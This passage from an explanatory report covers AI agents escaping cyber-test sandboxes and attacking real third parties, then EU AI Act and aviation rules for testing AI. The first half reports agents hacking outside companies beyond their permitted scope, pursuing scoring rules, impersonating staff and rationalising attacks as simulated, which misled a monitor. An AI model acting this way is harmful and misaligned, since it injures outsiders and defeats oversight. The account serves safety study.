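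Agents seem more likely to go beyond the test when tasks are very hard. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700 ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47). In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went beyond the test in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

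Most of OpenAI's agents had already obtained the flag by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the scoring software also checked how an agent had found the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the extra days of hacking did not raise their scores. OpenAI learned of this motive from the agents' written reasoning and messages.

### Did the agents recognise real targets?

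One OpenAI agent wrote that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and that this was arguably unauthorised. Another hesitated until a second agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret. Before publishing its package, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. In July Anthropic accepted this reasoning as what the model actually believed and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September Anthropic withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's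 own statements.

For the September assessment, Anthropic's researchers separately showed other copies of Mythos 5 each output that the model had received during the incident. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly judged only about 1% to be real, had described 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for the rest. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the original model had a reason to doubt that a website was real. Its prompt had falsely stated that there was no internet access, and the copies had not seen that statement.

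The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the attack, up to about 88% of its answers were yes. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence that it was online had grown. Its answers also acknowledged possible harm more often when it was told they were private (27% against 13%).

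The strongest evidence comes from editing the record and letting the model continue from there. With clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote more often that it might be causing harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer. Like DeGrave's marker swaps on X-rays, this experiment changes the supposed cause and measures the effect. Its weakness is that the model resumes from its own earlier steps and may simply continue in the same way.

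Examining the model's internals added little. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and a second tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Together, the results "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than these tools, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

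*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied AISI's own case in a simulation. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16.

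When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. Adding an explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than giving the facts alone, although with so few samples, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, though for some of them this depended on how the researchers worded the question.

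Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour "motivated reasoning" because its invalid arguments always supported continuing. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too.

Both investigations show fairly well that Mythos 5's statements about its target had little influence on whether it attacked. Neither shows that it secretly knew its targets were real, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was aware of misleading anyone. Both investigations rely heavily on what the model wrote, and Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence about the causes in training is indirect. METR has agreed to review Anthropic's incidents independently, and AISI is also sharing its records with METR.

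### Changes to the test environments

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which AISI dated 1 October, reports that AISI has made the three changes it promised and can resume most of its testing. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, software monitors runs live, and AISI has revised how it designs tasks and their environments, including by checking that an agent can solve a task by the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

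OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more thoroughly. It also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. OpenAI also paused part of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

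Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. Outside testers must now meet set requirements before they run its unreleased models without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic says its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch behaviour like this. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor to the wrong conclusion too. A misleading explanation can therefore make a safeguard fail as well as confuse an investigator.

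Incidents continued after these changes began. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. In October, agents in an outside firm's test probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents did not get any private data. The test was an alignment test, so tighter rules for cyber tests alone would not have covered it.

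### Safer copies of the same tests

Both Anthropic and AISI now also test for this behaviour in full simulations, where another model invents the outside world and no real person is at risk. In Anthropic's version, which has no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI's version has 100 scenarios and counts how often a model tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

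| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better in AISI's scenarios than in Anthropic's, so neither figure is a good estimate of what they would do elsewhere. In both simulations, the two models attacked less often than Mythos 5.

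It is less clear whether the newer Claude models are better aligned, because they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from this evaluation awareness. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often if it believed its targets were real, since it wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

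Removing the danger therefore restores some of the artificiality that AISI had used the open internet to avoid. Demand for realistic tests is also growing as models become more capable. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have already beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

### The revised risk rating

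Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited these disclosures when it raised the alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The new models seemed to behave better than Mythos 5 in the simulations, but the incidents had also exposed gaps in Anthropic's tests. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and they had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

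As with blind audits, a clean result is weaker evidence when the hit rate is lower. If the chance of a severe flaw was 5% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to about 0.5% if the hit rate is 90%, but only to about 2.6% if the hit rate is 50%.

The incidents also weaken the other arguments in Anthropic's August risk report, that sandboxes, monitoring and human review would limit the harm from a flaw that tests had missed. In these runs, the sandbox was open and nobody was watching live. The filters on Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents the company reported in July, but they don't protect the public from a test that runs without them.

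### Two views of the incidents

AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. Irregular, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, similarly says the findings demonstrate "the need for rigorous testing". The tests revealed things the audits had not, and without them Anthropic might still rate the risk as very low.

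Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that AI companies often run models internally without safeguards or enough safety testing, and that this may have contributed to some of the incidents. Chan also doubted that the evaluations published before a release reflect how the companies use their models.

The evidence supports much of this criticism. The tests measured hacking ability, and none was designed to detect attacks on outsiders. Network alerts and a search of old transcripts revealed the attacks, and the two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code did not know about the test and had not agreed to take part in it. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must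 prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, a standard that its July test did not meet.

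## European law: the AI Act and the aviation rules

The main European law on testing AI before release is the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Among the AI systems that companies may sell, those it classes as "high-risk" face the strictest rules. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring loan applicants, sorting job applications or recognising faces. Others are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift. The Act contains many rules about tests but few about explanations. Aircraft come under separate rules, which are more detailed on both.

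### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but sets no numbers. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) chooses the metrics and, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, must state them and the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act uses "robustness" for resistance to faults and errors, and "cybersecurity" for resistance to attacks such as poisoned training data. Under the Act, a classifier that works in fog but fails when someone alters a few pixels therefore has a cybersecurity problem.

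Under Article 9, the provider must test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set beforehand. This prevents a company from choosing a pass mark to fit its results. But the Act doesn't fix the threshold or the number of test cases. A company that tested 60 X-rays with pneumonia and missed none could claim, by the 3/n rule, a miss rate below 5%. An assessor would have to decide whether 5% is appropriate. Article 10 also requires the data to reflect the setting where people will use the system, so an assessor would have grounds to reject a test that used only images from the training hospitals.

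Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the accuracy the provider measured and any known circumstances that could lower it. Instructions for the pneumonia network that Zech's team trained would have to include a warning that its performance dropped at an outside hospital.

The duty to explain is weaker. The instructions must describe how the system can help explain its output, but only "where applicable". On the most natural reading, a hospital must be able to tell what a score of 0.8 means and when to distrust it, but need not know which pixels produced it. A company that supplies heat maps must describe them, but no article expressly requires it to test whether they are faithful. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the Act turns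 some of the ethical principles in its introductory recitals into binding requirements. Explainability is one of those principles, but Article 13 makes it binding only in this limited form.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, which Newton's Tree looked for in Glasgow. Article 86 lets people seriously affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system, such as rejected loan applicants, ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. A lender could probably explain these in plain words without calculating Shapley values.

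### Who checks

A conformity assessment establishes whether a system meets the high-risk requirements. The provider carries it out alone or with a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July, changed the dates when the high-risk requirements apply.

| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
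|---|---|---|
| Loan-scoring model | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Face-recognition system | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Chest X-ray classifier | Usually a notified body for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft taxiing network | Aviation authorities | When aviation law adopts them |

For the loan model, the provider checks its own documents, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. A bank that buys the model can't assume from the mark that anyone else has tested it.

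A notified body examines the technical documents, including signed and dated test reports. It can demand more tests or run its own, and it can see the training and test data. It gets the model's parameters, which white-box testing requires, only when all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. An assessor who only repeated the provider's tests could not distinguish the two models in the theorem by Shakhovska and colleagues, because they give the same answers on every test case. New tests could distinguish them only if the assessor thought to vary the right feature.

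The Omnibus also introduces codes that record what each notified body is competent to assess. A chest X-ray classifier, for example, comes under one code for medical devices and another for systems that process images. Existing notified bodies for medical devices can assess systems against the AI requirements for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Missing standards and later dates

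The Act gives no numbers or test methods, so in practice harmonised standards will probably determine how much testing is enough. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. For face recognition and some products, following the standards can also make an outside assessment unnecessary.

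The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for products, but the EU postponed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect. The Omnibus also mentions delays in setting up national authorities.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the EU only gave itself more time. This criticism of the amendments is fair for Articles 13 and 15, because the Omnibus left their wording unchanged.

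The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already on sale are exempt. If a company sells the first copy of an X-ray classifier on 1 August 2028, it can keep selling new copies for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Retraining the network might end the exemption, which gives the company a reason not to update an old classifier. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

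### Sandboxes and real-world tests

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other countries. EP Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a sandbox as a "controlled framework" in which a company can develop and test a system for a limited time under supervision. The company and the supervising authority first agree on a plan, which may include tests in real conditions.

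Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what the participants learned. The company can use the report in a conformity assessment, and notified bodies must take it "positively into account" to speed up the assessment. But as with the UK's AI Airlock, taking part does not mean the system is approved, and the authority has not certified that it meets Article 15.

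An exit report's value depends on what happened in the sandbox. A notified body could make good use of a report that recorded 1,000 randomly drawn cases and every error, but not one that recorded six helpful meetings. Article 58, as reproduced by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the European Commission to set common rules on plans and exit reports, and the Commission drafted rules for sandboxes in late 2025.

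According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, participants remain liable for any damage their experiments cause to others. If they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, they do not face administrative fines under the Act. The authority can stop the tests if nothing else would reduce a serious risk.

Article 60 of the AI Act lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. The provider needs an approved plan and, with some exceptions for law enforcement, the participants' informed consent. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The provider is liable for any damage caused during the test.

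The authority approves the trial and not the system, so its approval is no evidence that the system works.

The Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets countries allow similar tests of cars, aircraft and other products that have their own safety laws. It carries over most of the conditions in Article 60, but not the condition that outputs can be reversed or disregarded. The omission is understandable, since a steering decision can't be reversed after a crash, but it leaves out a safeguard where a mistake could do the most damage. These tests therefore rely more on human supervision and on each product's safety laws.

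### The most capable general-purpose models

Separate articles cover general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks.

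Nobody has to approve the model before its release. Article 55 does not mention explanations or readings of a model's internals, so it does not specifically require steering experiments like Anthropic's. A company can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies, but the code does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, make a company restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92, it can also do its own evaluation of a model if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and its access can extend to the source code.

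The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules for the AI Office's evaluations, which took effect on 10 August and cover technical access and the choice of independent experts. The office has few people for this work. The title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* indicates that fewer than a third of its staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect.

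The office's first case soon arose from the incidents in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office sent the providers of the most advanced models requests for information on security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

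Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under scrutiny. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient. On 9 October the European Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting about incidents in which companies lost control of models.

Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

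### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The agents attacked outsiders during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over the incidents.

Article 2 does not exclude tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines such a test as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to gather data and check whether the system complies. The agents attacked real companies, but they did so by breaking out of a hacking test, which hardly fits that definition.

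Article 55 supports a better argument, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

This argument is stronger for a model that was already on the market when its developer tested it. For an unreleased model, the developer could reply that Article 55 did not yet apply. If that reply succeeded, a developer could break the Act by skipping a test of hacking ability, but not by running the test so carelessly that the model attacked someone. Other laws, such as those against computer misuse, might still apply.

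### The aviation agency's framework

Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The Omnibus added that instruction to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, prepares the technical rules.

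EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* is a 283-page concept paper. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. EASA left more autonomous systems and large language models for later. The paper sets objectives that a developer can already use, but EASA does not consider them definitive, and meeting them does not guarantee approval.

The framework has four parts:

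- **Trustworthiness analysis** describes what the system does and where, then examines its safety, security and ethical effects.
- **Learning assurance** provides evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the data, the training and the finished network.
- **Explainability** gives engineers and users the information they need about the system's behaviour.
- **Safety risk mitigation** deals with the risk that remains because nobody fully understands the network.

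The last of these could include a backup system. In its current paper, EASA has divided explainability in two, so that explanations for engineers now fall under learning assurance and explanations for pilots under human factors.

### From a V to a W

Aviation engineers traditionally draw software development as a V. They work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up through tests of each level. They also trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Such tracing does not work for a neural network, because no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37.

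EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean therefore developed a W-shaped process. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, apply it to a visual traffic detector, in which a network looks for other aircraft in camera images. They chose this example because it could make flying safer, is about as complex as future products are likely to be, and could help aircraft become more autonomous. The process has nine steps:

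1. Engineers write the requirements for the system and the network.
2. They collect and label separate images for training, validation and testing.
3. They choose the metrics, the candidate designs and a way to select between them.
4. They train the candidates and use the validation images to pick the best one.
5. They run that network on the test images and study its failures.
6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
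7. They check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. They independently check that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly.
9. They test the complete system against the original requirements.

The drawing has two dips because the engineers build and check the network twice, first as a trained model and then as the version that will fly. The second check is necessary because converting the model can change its answers. To save memory, engineers may store each weight with fewer digits. If the detector reports an aircraft only when its score is above 0.5, this rounding could lower a score from 0.503 to 0.497 and remove the aircraft from the pilot's display.

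Cima and colleagues also warn against uncontrolled testing of several networks on the same test images. Suppose 20 networks each detect 90% of aircraft and make independent errors. On 400 test images, the best of them will typically score about 93% by luck. A team that reported only this score would overstate the network's accuracy.

### The operational design domain

For a traffic detector, the operational design domain (the conditions in which it has to work) might be daylight, visibility above 5 km and altitudes below 3,000 metres. EASA distinguishes this domain from the operational domain of the whole system. For example, an aircraft could fly at night as long as it switched the detector off at dusk and warned the pilot.

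The domain determines how much data the developers need. If they divide each of six conditions, such as sun angle, cloud and distance, into five bands, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. With 100 images for each combination, they would need about 1.6 million images.

The images must be complete, so that they cover the whole domain, and representative, so that conditions occur about as often as in real flight. These aims conflict. If an aircraft appears directly in front of a low sun in one image in 10,000, a representative set of 100,000 images would contain only about ten such cases. A developer could add more to test how the network handles them, but would then have to give them less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

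Once the aircraft is in service, the system also has to detect when an image falls outside these conditions, a check that Cima and colleagues call essential. For instance, a monitor could reject images taken with water on the lens, but its developers would have to measure how many bad images it accepts and how many good ones it rejects.

### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

An engineer working on the detector needs to know whether the network has learned a shortcut. If nearly every aircraft in the training images is above the horizon, the network might miss aircraft below it. The engineer could paste the same aircraft above and below the horizon and compare the scores, much as DeGrave's team swapped markers on X-rays. EASA's explanations for engineers also cover the period after a flight, when an investigator may need to work out why the system missed something.

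A pilot has much less time. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 240 knots cover about 123 metres a second, so from 3 km away they would meet in 24 seconds. A box around the other aircraft, with its direction and some indication of the detector's confidence, would be more useful than a heat map of the network's activity, which would distract the pilot.

Explanations for engineers and pilots therefore need different tests. An explanation for engineers has to be faithful. For pilots, developers also need to test whether the display leads to faster and better decisions. A box that looks equally convincing around a bird and an aircraft would fail that test, even if it accurately showed what the network had detected.

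Cima and colleagues discuss both uses. They also distinguish methods that explain a system's overall behaviour, which are more relevant to certification, from methods that explain a single output.

### Three billion hours without a failure

For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to complete the three billion failure-free hours that the 3/n rule requires. Small aeroplanes have easier targets, but even a target of one failure in a million hours would require three million failure-free hours of testing.

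Engineers therefore calculate the risk from its parts. Suppose an aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 100,000 hours. The pilot misses it 10% of the time, a radio-based warning system misses it 1% of the time, and the camera network misses it 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the collision rate per hour is

0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. The network now has to detect only 90% of aircraft, and 30 test encounters without a miss would be enough to support that.

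This calculation is weak because it assumes that the pilot's misses and the network's misses are independent. Haze makes an aircraft hard to see for both the pilot and the camera. If the network misses 80% of the aircraft that the pilot misses, the collision rate is eight in a billion, even though the network's overall miss rate may be 10%. Developers would therefore need to test the network on the encounters that pilots find hardest, not just on 30 ordinary ones.

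Combining several images has the same problem. If a detector misses an aircraft in 10% of images, the chance of missing it in all of five independent images is one in 100,000. But five images taken within a second are almost identical, so a detector that misses the aircraft in the first will probably miss it in the others.

Aviation has always required more than testing to show that ordinary software is safe enough. Its main software standard, DO-178C, requires more evidence as the consequences of a failure get worse. For the most critical software, this includes independent reviews and tests that exercise every decision in the code. But a neural network's code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and a handful of images may be enough to run all of it, so these tests may show little about how the network handles other images. Learning assurance fills this gap with evidence about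 the data, the training and the network after it is converted for use. Mathematical proofs of robustness can add to this evidence, but mostly for small networks and narrow ranges of input.

This evidence is useful because each step can reveal a different kind of error, such as missing weather conditions or a rounding problem, but it does not establish a failure rate. Two teams could follow the W-shaped process equally carefully and produce networks that fail at different rates in flight. The case for a system as critical as an airliner's flight controls would still depend on backups that do not fail in the same conditions as the network.

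### From guidance to binding rules

By 2022, EASA had received a proposal to put a neural network in an aircraft as part of a certification project. Its rules for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics, so it issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). This is a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that existing rules don't fully address. The applicant must meet every applicable objective in EASA's first guidance, which covered only Level 1 and was otherwise optional. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition is the same text with a British cover.

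EASA proposed more general rules in 2025, in notice NPA 2025-07. EASA says the notice sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The news site Aviación al Día reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2, was open for comment for three months, and leaves generative models for a later extension. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit the general framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was still moving towards those requirements while developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

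EASA does not appear to have approved a neural network for a safety-critical task in flight under this framework so far. Daedalean has worked with the avionics makers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring such a system to market. Daedalean's study with EASA was research, and it carries a disclaimer that readers should not expect any future certification based on it.
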